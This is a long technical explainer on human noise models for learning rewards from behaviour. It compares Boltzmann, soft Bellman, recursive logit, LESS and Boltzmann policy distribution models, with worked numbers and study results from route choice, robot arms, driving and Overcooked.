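The reward for continuations makes sense if the random errors reflect real features of the options. A traveller who reaches the second fork may see that one road is blocked and another is clear, and will do better on average with three roads to choose from than with one. If the errors are slips, having three equally good roads is no better than having one. So here too, the analyst has to decide whether the randomness is error or changing preference.

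Pitis defends the bonus as the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed. The derivation assumes that the probability of picking an option depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. With four equally good roads, removing one lowers the soft value by ln(4/3)/β, which corresponds to a probability of 1/4. If the menu were worth only its average reward, removing a road would not lower its value, whether the person picked that road a quarter or half of the time, so the loss could not determine the probability. Pitis calls the assumption strong, and whether people value menus this way has to be tested against data.

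Economists have a model that lets the data decide. In *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (2015), Fudenberg and Strzalecki subtract a penalty from the value of a menu that grows with the logarithm of its size. With the penalty measured in units of 1/β, the value of a menu of $n$ options becomes

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln \sum_a \exp(\beta Q_a) - \kappa \ln n\Big)$$

At κ = 0 this is the soft Bellman model, and the traveller goes left 25% of the time. At κ = 1 the bonus for equally good roads disappears, and the traveller goes left 50% of the time. At κ = 2 the traveller dislikes the longer menu and goes left 75% of the time. But κ is an additional parameter, and we can't tell from choices at a single fork whether the traveller dislikes long menus or likes the left road.

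### When chance affects the outcome

If every action has only one possible result, the trajectory-level and soft Bellman models are the same. In the soft Bellman model, each step adds $\beta\,(r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}})$ to the logarithm of the trajectory's probability. Over the whole trajectory, every $V$ except the one at the start cancels, leaving β times the total reward, minus a constant.

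The two models make different predictions when outcomes depend partly on chance. In Gleave and Toyer's example, a traveller can take a long, safe path to the goal or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The natural way to extend the trajectory-level model is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. This is equivalent to subtracting only (ln 2)/β from the lucky trajectory's reward, however bad the unlucky one is. Even if the disaster has a reward of −100, the model gives the shortcut a higher probability than the safe path if the traveller discounts later rewards heavily enough.

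Suppose the safe path is worth 0 and the shortcut is worth 2 or −4 with equal chance, so its average is −1. With β = 1, the soft Bellman model predicts that the traveller takes the shortcut 27% of the time. The trajectory-level model gives the lucky trajectory a weight of ½ × exp(2) = 3.7, against 1 for the safe path and almost nothing for the unlucky trajectory. It therefore predicts that the traveller takes the shortcut and gets lucky 79% of the time. This is impossible, because even a traveller who always took the shortcut would get lucky only half the time. The error arises because the model treats the shortcut's outcome as if the traveller chose it.

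The reverse mismatch also causes an error. Suppose a traveller follows the soft Bellman model on many trips, and we fit the trajectory-level model to those trips. Lucky and unlucky trips are equally common, so the program assigns both a reward of −1, as if the traveller didn't care whether the shortcut ends well or badly.

Gleave and Toyer point out that two popular methods for learning rewards in complex settings, guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, rely on results that hold only when each action has a single possible outcome in a given state. These methods are much faster because they don't solve the soft Bellman equation exactly for every candidate reward. An analyst who uses them on driving or on games with dice should check how much outcomes depend on chance.

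### The same model in transport research

Transport researchers independently developed the soft Bellman model to predict which routes people take. Mogens Fosgerau and others published their version, the recursive logit, in 2013. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) shows that it gives the same probabilities as a logit over every possible route. In the tutorial's example, four routes have lengths of 2, 3, 4 and 6, and reward is minus length. The routes of length 3 and 4 share their first road. The last column shows what the action-level model would predict.

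| Route | Length | Recursive logit | Action-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 65.7% | 72.1% |
| Through one junction | 3 | 24.2% | 19.4% |
| Through two junctions | 4 | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Slow road | 6 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The difference is only a few percentage points here because the second route through the junctions is a poor one and adds little value.

A city has far too many routes to list, and for years the usual approach was to pick a set of plausible ones and fit a logit to those. Zimmermann and Frejinger tested this with simulated travellers on a network with 15 routes, where the true weight on travel time was −2. With a list of the five best routes, the fitting program failed to converge and ended on a weight of +3.35, which would mean that people prefer longer journeys. With twelve routes, the estimate was −2.06. The recursive logit, which needs no list, gave −2.15, and it gave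 −2.04 when the simulated travellers considered only twelve of the routes. So in this test, including routes that nobody considered did little harm, but leaving out routes that people took made the estimate badly wrong.

A drawback of allowing every route is that some go round in circles. When Zimmermann and Frejinger added a road that created a loop, the model gave about 3% of trips to routes that used it. Loops can also leave the model without a solution. If every junction offers two roads that lead back into the network, each costing $c$, the number of routes doubles with each step, and the sum over routes is finite only if β$c$ is above ln 2 (about 0.69).

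The recursive logit also inherits the red bus problem, since it treats the errors on overlapping routes as independent. The nested recursive logit addresses this by letting the noise differ from one junction to the next, much as nested logit gives each nest its own $\beta_k$. For the traveller choosing between one road and three, let μ be the inverse temperature at the first fork and $\beta_k$ the one at the second. The probability of going left is then

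$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,\mu/\beta_k}}$$

This is 25% when $\beta_k$ equals μ, 37% when $\beta_k$ is twice μ, and close to 50% when $\beta_k$ is very large. The nested version therefore covers the range between the soft Bellman and action-level answers, and we can estimate from data where people fall in that range.

In one study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links, the recursive logit took an hour to fit and the nested version took 336 hours, though Zimmermann and Frejinger warn that such times depend on the hardware and software. Both versions require a route's reward to be the sum of the rewards of its roads. This fits poorly with a quality like steepness, where one hard climb may matter more than the total.

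### Why β depends on length

Suppose a task consists of separate steps, each with a right and a wrong move, and every wrong move lowers the reward by 1. All three models give the same probabilities in this case. At β = 2, the person gets each step right 88% of the time, so the chance of a flawless run is 28% over 10 steps and 0.2% over 50. A flawless run is still more likely than any other single run, but over 50 steps there are about a million billion other runs, which together account for nearly all the probability.

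People's errors may not accumulate like this. Suppose that most steps are routine, that someone's mistakes come from a few difficult decisions, and that the long task has no more of these than the short one. They might then complete each task flawlessly 28% of the time. Fitting the model to the short task gives β = 2, and fitting it to the long task gives β = 3.7. With β = 3.7, the model predicts a flawless run of the short task 78% of the time.

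The same thing can happen when only the rate at which a computer records the person's actions changes. Suppose the 10-step task is recorded as 50 steps, with a penalty of 0.2 for each wrong move so that the worst possible total stays the same. At β = 2, the expected loss rises from 1.2 to 4.0, because a wrong move is now about two-thirds as likely as a correct one. A β estimated from data recorded at one rate shouldn't be used with data recorded at another.

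### Noise on plans

People may choose among plans, which could explain errors that don't grow with the length of the task. Someone crossing a city decides whether to walk, take a taxi or catch a train, and then carries out the decision without reconsidering every step. If the 50-step task consists of five plans, and the person picks each plan with β = 2 and carries it out perfectly, the chance of a flawless run is 53%.

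In Cundy and Filan's model, the person uses the Boltzmann formula with self-consistent values to pick from a list of single actions and "options", which are ready-made policies for reaching a particular place. The person can follow an option more reliably than they choose between options. Suppose a taxi driver's workplace is next door to the passenger's destination, so the driver takes the familiar route to work first. The ordinary Boltzmann model, with noise only on single actions, might infer that the driver enjoys the streets near work. In a simulated taxi world, the ordinary model assigned lower probability to the true reward as it was given more trips by a driver who planned with options.

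They also tested the idea on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Given a player's first few clicks, the program had to pick the target from two articles equally far from the player's current page. It was right 62% of the time on average with noise on single clicks only, and 66% with options for reaching popular articles, such as those on the United States or Europe. The best fit used about 150 options, with β = 0.4 for choosing between options and β = 3 for carrying them out. Without options, changing β made almost no difference to the fit.

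Four points is a modest gain, and an earlier program that used hand-made features of the articles still did better. The model also requires a list of options or a guess at one. When Cundy and Filan left the driver's options unknown in the taxi world, the program gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the ordinary model. But there were only 16 possible destinations. The data contain only actions, so the program has to consider every way of dividing them into options, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

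### Comparing clips of behaviour

Length matters in a different way when a rater watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. The rater has only two options, so the number of possible trajectories is irrelevant, but the gap between the two clips' total rewards grows with their length. If one clip is better by 0.1 per step, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time after 10 steps and 99% after 50. Raters who judge by overall impression might choose it 73% of the time in both cases, and β would have to be a fifth as large for the longer clips to fit their choices.

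Raters may also think about what happens after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores that a rater might give a clip:

| Score | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | Only the rewards in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \big(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big)$ | How far each action falls short of the best one |
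| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | The rewards in the clip plus what the rater expects afterwards |

In the formulas, $V^*$ is the optimal value of a state and $V$ is the rater's own estimate, which may be wrong. Cumulative advantage corresponds to action-level noise because it measures each action by the best that could follow.

Suppose a robot is looking for treasure and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. Partial return favors A because it has fewer steps. A rater who expects A to lead to a dead end will prefer B. But a rater who wrongly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge, where the treasure is, will prefer A. A program that knows the true map and assumes cumulative advantage will infer that this rater values the left edge for its own sake. A program that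 assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to the rater's expectations, and so recover the correct reward.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions, one being that the rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue. They also show that a program assuming bootstrapped return learns a suitable reward even if raters really use partial return, whereas the reverse isn't generally true. But the program has to learn a second function, the rater's expectations, as well as the reward.

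### Which level fits people

Few studies use human data to directly compare the levels at which noise can be placed. Cundy and Filan's result supports placing it on plans rather than single clicks, but they didn't test the trajectory-level or soft Bellman models. In Bobu and colleagues' route experiment, 41% of people went left, which is closer to the action-level prediction of 50% than to the trajectory-level prediction of 25%. However, the three routes on the right were so alike that people may have treated them as one.

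The soft Bellman model and the action-level model both assume that errors are independent from one action to the next, and this assumption may also matter more than the choice of level. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* reports that a soft Bellman policy predicted real players' next moves in the cooking game Overcooked no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens, while a model that lets errors repeat did far better.

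An analyst who can design the task can use a fork like the one above to test whether the noise belongs on actions or on whole trajectories. One side should have a single continuation, and the other should have several that are equally good but clearly different, so that similarity doesn't explain the result. About 30 independent choices can distinguish 50% from 25%, but detecting a drop from 50% to 41% takes about 240. Replacing some of the good continuations with worse ones then helps distinguish the action-level model from its self-consistent version, since only the self-consistent one predicts that people will avoid the fork. The simplest check on β is to fit it separately to short and long versions of the same task, with the same rewards, and compare the estimates.

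## Applying the model to continuous movements and actions

In the examples so far, the person had a list of options, such as four roads or two answers. A driver setting a speed or someone guiding a robot arm chooses from a continuous range instead. There are then infinitely many options, and no single one has a probability above zero. The Boltzmann model has to give a density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability of choosing within that range:

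$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(\beta r(x))}{\int \exp(\beta r(x'))\,dx'}$$

Applying the Boltzmann model to continuous movements and actions adds two difficulties. The probability density depends on how we measure the options, and the integral over whole trajectories is too large to calculate exactly.

### The same speeds, counted two ways

Suppose a driver can choose any speed from 0 to 1, where 1 is the car's top speed, and finds them all equally good. The Boltzmann model then spreads the probability evenly over speed, so the chance of a speed below 0.5 is 50%. An engineer who works with the car's energy might record the square of the speed instead, which also runs from 0 to 1. The model then spreads the probability evenly over squared speed, so for the same driver and the same rewards, the chance of a speed below 0.5 is 25%, because 0.5 squared is 0.25.

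Switching from kilometres to miles per hour doesn't change the model's predictions, because it multiplies every density by the same constant, which cancels. The predictions can change when the relationship between the two measures is nonlinear, such as between speed and journey time, or between the angles of a robot's joints and the position of its hand.

We can make the choice explicit by writing

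$$p(x) \propto \mu(x)\,\exp(\beta r(x))$$

where μ, the base measure, describes how densely the options are packed before rewards matter. Counting evenly in squared speed is the same as counting in speed with μ = 2 × speed. Pitis notes that the axioms behind the Boltzmann model don't supply μ, so it is a separate modelling decision. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, makes this decision by counting evenly in whatever coordinates its user has chosen for the actions.

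In reward inference, a wrong base measure produces a false preference. If drivers spread evenly over speed but the program uses a uniform base measure over squared speed, it will infer that a speed of 0.25 is better than a speed of 0.5 by (ln 2)/β, or 0.69/β. The error shrinks as β grows. If a driver's favourite speed is 0.5 and the reward falls by the square of the distance from it, the model with squared speed as the coordinate predicts a most common speed of 0.59 at β = 10 and 0.51 at β = 100. The choice of coordinates therefore matters most for noisy behaviour, which is where people most need a model of noise.

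### The integral over all trajectories

For a trajectory τ with total reward $r(\tau)$, the model is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta r(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(\beta r(\tau'))\,d\tau'$$

An arm with seven joints that receives 20 commands a second for five seconds has trajectories made of 700 numbers, and $Z$ is an integral over all 700. $Z$ also changes with every candidate reward the fitting program tries. One way to calculate it is to divide the states and actions into a grid. Levine and Koltun (2012) tried this on a simulated arm in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, but the grid became unmanageable with more than two links. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls this integral the main computational challenge for methods of this kind.

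$Z$ is the only part of the formula that represents what the person could have done instead, so any error in it that varies with the reward biases the reward the program infers.

### A Gaussian around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun avoid the integral by looking only at trajectories close to the one the person demonstrated. They approximate the reward there by a quadratic curve, which turns the density into a Gaussian with a known integral. This is called the Laplace approximation. For a single action with β = 1, let $g$ be the slope of the reward at the demonstrated action and $h$ be how sharply the reward curves downwards there. Then

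$$\ln p \approx -\frac{g^2}{2h} + \frac{1}{2}\ln h - \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

For a whole trajectory, $g$ becomes a vector of slopes and $h$ a matrix of curvatures. The formula favours rewards that put the demonstration near the top of a steep peak. It is exact if the reward is quadratic and the actions have no limits.

The formula leaves out better options that are further away. Suppose someone takes a scenic road, and one candidate reward makes the motorway better by 3. If the two peaks have the same width, under the Boltzmann model a person with this reward would take the scenic road only 5% of the time, which counts heavily against the candidate. The approximation doesn't include the motorway, so it gives this candidate the same score as one that makes the motorway worse by 3. So the program can learn how the person likes to drive along a road, but not why they chose that road.

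Levine and Koltun regard this as an advantage when people are good at details but poor at planning, like a driver who takes every turn well but chose the wrong route. In a simulated navigation task, they trained several methods on paths that no small change would improve, though better paths existed. Their method learned the right behaviour, but two earlier ones didn't, however many examples they received. When people do choose the best route, the approximation discards that information.

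The method also needs smooth features, so it works badly with a penalty that jumps the moment a car touches the kerb. If the demonstration lies in a valley of the candidate reward, $h$ is negative and the formula is undefined. Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature at the start of the fit and gradually removing it.

They also learned rewards from people driving a simulated car in three styles. The learned reward led to an average speed of 158.1 km/h for the aggressive style, compared with 158.2 km/h for the people, and 97.5 km/h for tailgating, compared with 115.3 km/h. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) calls the approximation's accuracy questionable when the reward is complex, and draws sample trajectories from the model instead.

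### Sampled trajectories and their weights

The other common approach estimates $Z$ from a random sample. If a sampler produces trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_M$ with density $q$, then

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(\beta r(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$, known as importance weighting, corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. Without the division, $q$ replaces the base measure, and the program infers $r - (\ln q)/\beta$ instead of $r$. The inferred reward is therefore too low for trajectories that the sampler produces often.

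For example, suppose people's movements vary around a target with a standard deviation of 1, and the sampler's movements vary around the same target with a standard deviation of 2. Without weights, the fitted model predicts movements with a standard deviation of 1.15. If the sampler's standard deviation is 1.2, the prediction rises to 1.8. If the sampler matched people exactly, the program would infer that they had no preference at all. This is a problem because the best sampler for estimating $Z$ does match people. According to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), the best sampler is the distribution of the demonstrations under the true reward.

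*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) tested the effect of the weights in a simulation of a moving point, using 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. Without weights, the method recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the variation around it. With weights, it estimated both fairly accurately. Calculating the weights requires the density of every trajectory in the sample, including the demonstrations, whose density is unknown in practice. Finn and colleagues estimated that density by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations, which lost little accuracy in this test.

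Even with the correct weights, a sample can miss whole regions. If it contains nothing like the demonstrations, the program can keep raising the demonstrations' reward without increasing its estimate of $Z$, so the fit can improve without limit. Finn and colleagues say this happened frequently when they fitted with small batches, until they added the demonstrations to the sample. Their method also retrains the sampler as the reward changes, so that new samples come from regions where the current reward is high.

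On a real robot, the method learned to place a plate in a rack every time, while an earlier method with a fixed sampler never succeeded. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept learning the reward while practising with the cup in its new position, and 34% of the time when it trained from scratch on a finished reward. Finn and colleagues explain that rewards learned for complex tasks tend to fit the demonstrations only locally. Such a reward may work well for a robot that copies the task, but an analyst should not rely on it to show what the person values in other situations.

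### The LESS model

Bobu and colleagues propose changing the model itself. They start from the attribute rule, the model in which options that share an attribute also share its probability, and use a trajectory's features as its attributes. Let φ(τ) be the list of features, such as length and distance from an obstacle. Their model, called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), is

$$p(\tau) \propto \frac{\exp\big(r(\tau)\big)}{\int s\big(\varphi(\tau), \tau'\big)\,d\tau'}$$

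where β is part of the reward. The function $s$ measures how similar two trajectories are:

$$s\big(\varphi(\tau), \tau'\big) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \varphi(\tau) - \varphi(\tau') \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The integral of $s$ is a kernel density estimate of how crowded the trajectory's neighbourhood is in feature space. A trajectory with many near-copies has a large denominator, so the copies split the probability that one trajectory would get. In practice, Bobu and colleagues replace both this integral and the normalizing integral with sums over a sample of trajectories.

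The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. Suppose all four routes in the fork example are equally good, and a single feature has the value 0 for the left route and 10, 11 and 12 for the three right-hand routes.

| Bandwidth σ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 100 | 25% |

With a tiny σ, no two routes are similar, and with a huge one they all are. Either way, every route has the same denominator and we are back to the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes the sampled trajectories most probable under the density estimate:

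$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_{\tau} \ln \sum_{\tau'} s\big(\varphi(\tau), \tau'\big)$$

An implementation should leave each trajectory out of its own inner sum. The printed formula includes it, and a trajectory's similarity to itself grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the best σ would be zero.

With a small σ and plenty of samples, LESS also removes the dependence on coordinates. It divides by the density of options in feature space, which gives equal regions of that space equal weight, however the sampler or the controls spread the options. If speed is the feature, the indifferent driver has a 50% chance of choosing a speed below 0.5, even if we sampled the options evenly in squared speed. If squared speed is the feature, the chance is 25%. The analyst therefore still chooses a base measure by choosing the features.

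### What the route experiment tested

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS with the route experiment described earlier, in which the share of people going left fell from 47.5% to 41% when there were two more routes on the right. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check, an extra route that went straight through the obstacle.

The prediction for the second figure uses the relative appeal of left and right in the first group, so it doesn't require knowing people's rewards. The odds of left against right in that group were 47.5 to 52.5, or 0.905. The Boltzmann model gives each of the two added right-hand routes the same weight as the original one, so it predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, will choose left. LESS counts the three right-hand routes as one and predicts 47.5% again.

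The 41% didn't differ significantly from the LESS prediction of 47.5%, but with only 37 people that is weak evidence for the model. Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, whose result places the true share within about 16 percentage points of the prediction, or between roughly 32% and 63%. The calculation treats the prediction as exact, although it comes from about 40 people and has a standard error of 8 points. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

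The experiment didn't test the density estimate or the choice of bandwidth, because Bobu and colleagues treated the three right-hand routes as identical and set the density to 1 on the left and 3 on the right. If the only feature had been path length, which was the same for all four routes, LESS would have given each route 25%, as the Boltzmann model does for equally good routes. So the correct prediction depends on including the side of the obstacle as a feature, even though it needn't affect the reward. An analyst who includes only features relevant to the reward may miss the similarity that people notice.

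### Learning rewards with LESS

The choice of model also affects how much a program learns from a demonstration. Suppose a person can carry a cup along ten paths at middle height or one path near the table. They choose a middle path, and we compare two explanations: that middle height is worth 1 more to them, or that they don't care about height. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the chosen path is only 1.06 times as likely if they prefer middle height as it is if they don't care. If they choose the low path instead, that choice is 2.35 times as likely if low height is worth 1 more to them as it is if they don't care. Under LESS, the ratio is 1.46 in both cases, because the ten middle paths count as one.

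Bobu and colleagues say this makes the Boltzmann model learn too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and too much from those in sparse ones. Whether that is a mistake depends on how people choose. If someone really does choose among eleven separate paths, taking one of the ten similar ones reveals little about their preferences.

Their simulations support this. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations with each model, on a grid with two objects that the simulated person might want to approach or avoid. Each model recovered the reward better than the other from demonstrations it had generated itself. This shows that using the wrong model makes the estimated reward less accurate, but it doesn't show which model matches people. In a further test, the simulated people judged similarity partly by a route's average position, a feature the program's model left out. LESS still recovered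 the reward better than the Boltzmann model, though Bobu and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the missing features separate the options completely.

In the robot-arm test, twelve volunteers physically guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a mug, and were told to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Nobody knew the volunteers' true rewards, so Bobu and colleagues measured how consistent the inferred rewards were. For each sample size (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories), they drew ten samples of alternative trajectories, inferred the reward with each, and measured how much the ten inferred rewards disagreed.

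With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the two did not differ significantly at 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar pattern. In the third task, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories. With all twelve demonstrations combined, the Boltzmann model was instead more consistent at the smallest sample size. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann fit and so kept its answer stable. A stable answer can still be wrong, and they say it remains unclear which model was more accurate here.

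An analyst who can draw a thousand samples therefore has little reason to adopt LESS for consistency alone. The sample also determines which movements the model assumes the person could have made, and *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) shows that including movements the person can't make can leave a robot confident in the wrong reward.

### A later test on real drivers

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Wu, Sun and colleagues, applies the idea behind LESS to recordings of cars at roundabouts. It uses a motion planner to generate alternatives to each recorded trajectory, and adds up their exponentiated rewards without weights. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also replaces the integral with a sum over a limited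 set of generated trajectories.

Without a correction, the distribution of trajectories the planner generates becomes the base measure. Wu and colleagues' planner generates speeds close to the fastest feasible ones, on the grounds that people tend to drive that way. The sample therefore contains many fast trajectories, and an unweighted fit would tend to understate how much drivers value speed. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. Like LESS, this approximates a uniform base measure over the features.

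They fitted rewards with and without this step. For cars driving alone, it raised the model's likelihood for all 33 test trajectories and cut the average distance between the predicted and actual paths from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For cars merging into traffic, it raised the likelihood in all 76 cases they compared, but the average distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. The likelihoods come from the planner's own samples, so the distances are the more independent measure, and by that measure the benefit is mixed.

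Wu and colleagues also compared their method with the other approximations, including one that replaces the integral with the single best trajectory under the current reward.

| Method | Average distance, driving alone | Average distance, merging | Time to fit, driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's samples, evened out | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 6 minutes |
| Local Gaussian | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 60 minutes |
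| Best trajectory only | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 1,800 minutes |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 40 minutes |

Guided cost learning had to learn its own features from only 80 recorded drives in the first case, and Wu and colleagues suggest this was too few for a neural network. The local Gaussian did nearly as well as the best method for cars driving alone, but was about twice as far off for merging. A merging driver has to decide whether to go first or give way, and each choice is a separate peak in the reward, which may be why an approximation around one peak did worse.

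Bins become impractical as the number of features grows. Ten bins for each of six features make a million bins, nearly all of them empty. Features also need a common scale, because with a single σ, a distance recorded in centimetres counts a hundred times as much as the same distance in metres. Wu and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the data, which is convenient but means that one extreme recording can determine the scale.

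Since neither method specifies which features people use to judge similarity, the analyst should fit the reward with two or three plausible sets of features or coordinates. If a preference changes sign between these fits, the data don't support it. If the analyst can collect more data, a better check is to record people in a task where the outcome is the same at any speed or along any path. The spread of their choices estimates μ directly, apart from any effect of comfort or effort, and the analyst can use that estimate in the main fit.

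## Modelling errors that a person repeats

The models so far treat the noise in each choice as independent, so once we know the reward and the person's state, their past actions don't change the prediction of the next one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* opens with someone who walks to work each day by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days running. On the fifth day, the Boltzmann model still predicts B with high confidence. Raising the reward of A until the prediction fits would be a mistake if the person takes A out of habit.

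### Drawing one policy and keeping to it

Laidlaw and Dragan's repair is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies. The person draws one policy π and follows it from then on, and better policies are more likely:

$$p(\pi) \propto \mu(\pi)\,\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards discounted, and μ is a base measure, as in the formula for continuous actions. This is the Boltzmann policy distribution, or BPD. To predict the next action, we average over policies, giving more weight to those that fit what the person has done so far:

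$$P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{past}) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid \text{past})\; d\pi$$

The base measure determines how consistent people are before rewards are taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. When its parameter α is 1, every list is equally likely, and a small α favours lists that put nearly all the probability on one action. If two routes are equally good and α = 0.2, about two-thirds of people take the same route at least 90% of the time, compared with 20% when α = 1.

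For two equally good routes, the prediction has a simple formula. After $n$ days on A and none on B,

$$P(\text{A next}) = \frac{\alpha + n}{2\alpha + n}$$

so with α = 0.2, four days on A raise the probability of A from 50% to 4.2/4.4, or 95%. The last column of the table is for a worse route A, where always taking A instead of B would cost a total of 2/β in discounted reward.

| Days on A so far | Equally good, α = 0.2 | Equally good, α = 1 | A worse, α = 0.2 |
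|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 | 95% | 83% | 93% |

A Boltzmann model that gave A a 20% chance on the first day would still give it 20% on the fifth. It would give four days in a row on A a probability of only 0.2%, compared with 11% under the BPD.

The BPD counts how often the person took each route and ignores the order. If someone takes route A for four days and then route B for four days, it predicts a 50% chance of each, although the person may have just discovered that B is shorter and switched for good.

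Another explanation for repetition is that people tend to do whatever they did last time. A simple model of this adds a bonus κ to the score of the previous action before applying the Boltzmann formula. With κ = 3 and two equally good routes, the person repeats yesterday's route 95% of the time. The two explanations make different predictions after the person switches routes. If someone takes route A for four days and then route B once, the BPD with α = 0.2 gives A a 78% chance on the sixth day, while the repetition bonus gives A a 5% chance.

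*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models a tendency to repeat actions alongside lapses, discounting and short-sighted planning. It estimates all of these together with the players' preferences, from choices in three games about shared resources. The joint model predicted unseen choices better than restricted versions of it and a model that assumes optimal planning. However, the players were language models, so the result doesn't show how strongly people tend to repeat actions.

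### Computing the distribution with neural networks

In a video game, a policy is a list of action probabilities for every state, and there is no simple formula for averaging over all policies. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, and outputs action probabilities. Each latent vector gives a different policy, so drawing one vector and keeping it fixed while the state changes amounts to drawing one person with one set of habits. In a small grid world where the player walks round an obstacle to pick apples, one number in the vector came to control which way the player went to the tree, and another controlled the way back.

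Training makes the network's distribution $q$ as close as possible to the BPD, which means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big] + \mathcal{H}(q)$$

The first term rewards policies that score well, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can increase it. The second term is the entropy of $q$, which rewards variety. Nobody can calculate it directly for a network like this, so Laidlaw and Dragan rewrite it as a constant minus the divergence between $q$ and the base distribution, which measures how different the two are.

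They estimate that divergence with a second network, the discriminator. It looks at ten states and actions from a policy and learns to give high scores to policies from $q$ and low scores to policies from the base distribution. If it learns this perfectly, its score for a policy is

$$d(\pi) = \ln\frac{q(\pi)}{p_{\text{base}}(\pi)}$$

and the average score of policies drawn from $q$ is the divergence. The policy network then trains to maximize the average of $\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)$. Suppose that the network produces a certain kind of policy five times as often as the base distribution does. That kind of policy gets a penalty of ln 5, or 1.6, so it needs an extra reward of 1.6/β to remain that common.

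After training, the program has to work out which policies fit the person's actions. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. The first estimates the latent vector directly and adjusts the estimate after each action. This is slow, and it assumes that the numbers in the vector are independent and that each has a single most likely value. For the second, they drew 50,000 policies from the network, recorded each of them playing once, and trained a sequence model (a transformer) on the recordings to predict the next action from everything before it. This model learns to adapt to a player without estimating the vector.

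This training uses no human data, but it requires a simulator of the task and a known reward. It is sometimes unstable, as training two networks against each other often is, and it needs larger batches of simulated play than training a single policy.

### Predicting players in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two players cook and deliver soup together in a small kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens, for about three minutes each, and tested how well each model predicted every action from the play before it. They compared the BPD with a Boltzmann model, a policy trained to play as well as possible with itself, and an imitation model trained on recordings of other people.

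Neither the Boltzmann model nor the optimal policy did better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The BPD, using its sequence model, did nearly as well as the imitation model, although its only human data were the player's own earlier actions in the same game. In each kitchen, a player returned to some states several times and made the same poor move each time. The BPD learned to predict this move, while the Boltzmann model continued to predict a better one. In every kitchen, a base measure with α = 1 led to worse predictions than one with α = 0.2, which supports the assumption that people are consistent.

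The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" nearly every time. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still not as well as the BPD or the imitation model. They also set β to 10 for both the Boltzmann model and the BPD instead of fitting it to the recordings. Ten was the lowest value at which the simulated players still earned much reward. Fitting β might have helped the Boltzmann model, but the model still couldn't have learned a player's habits.

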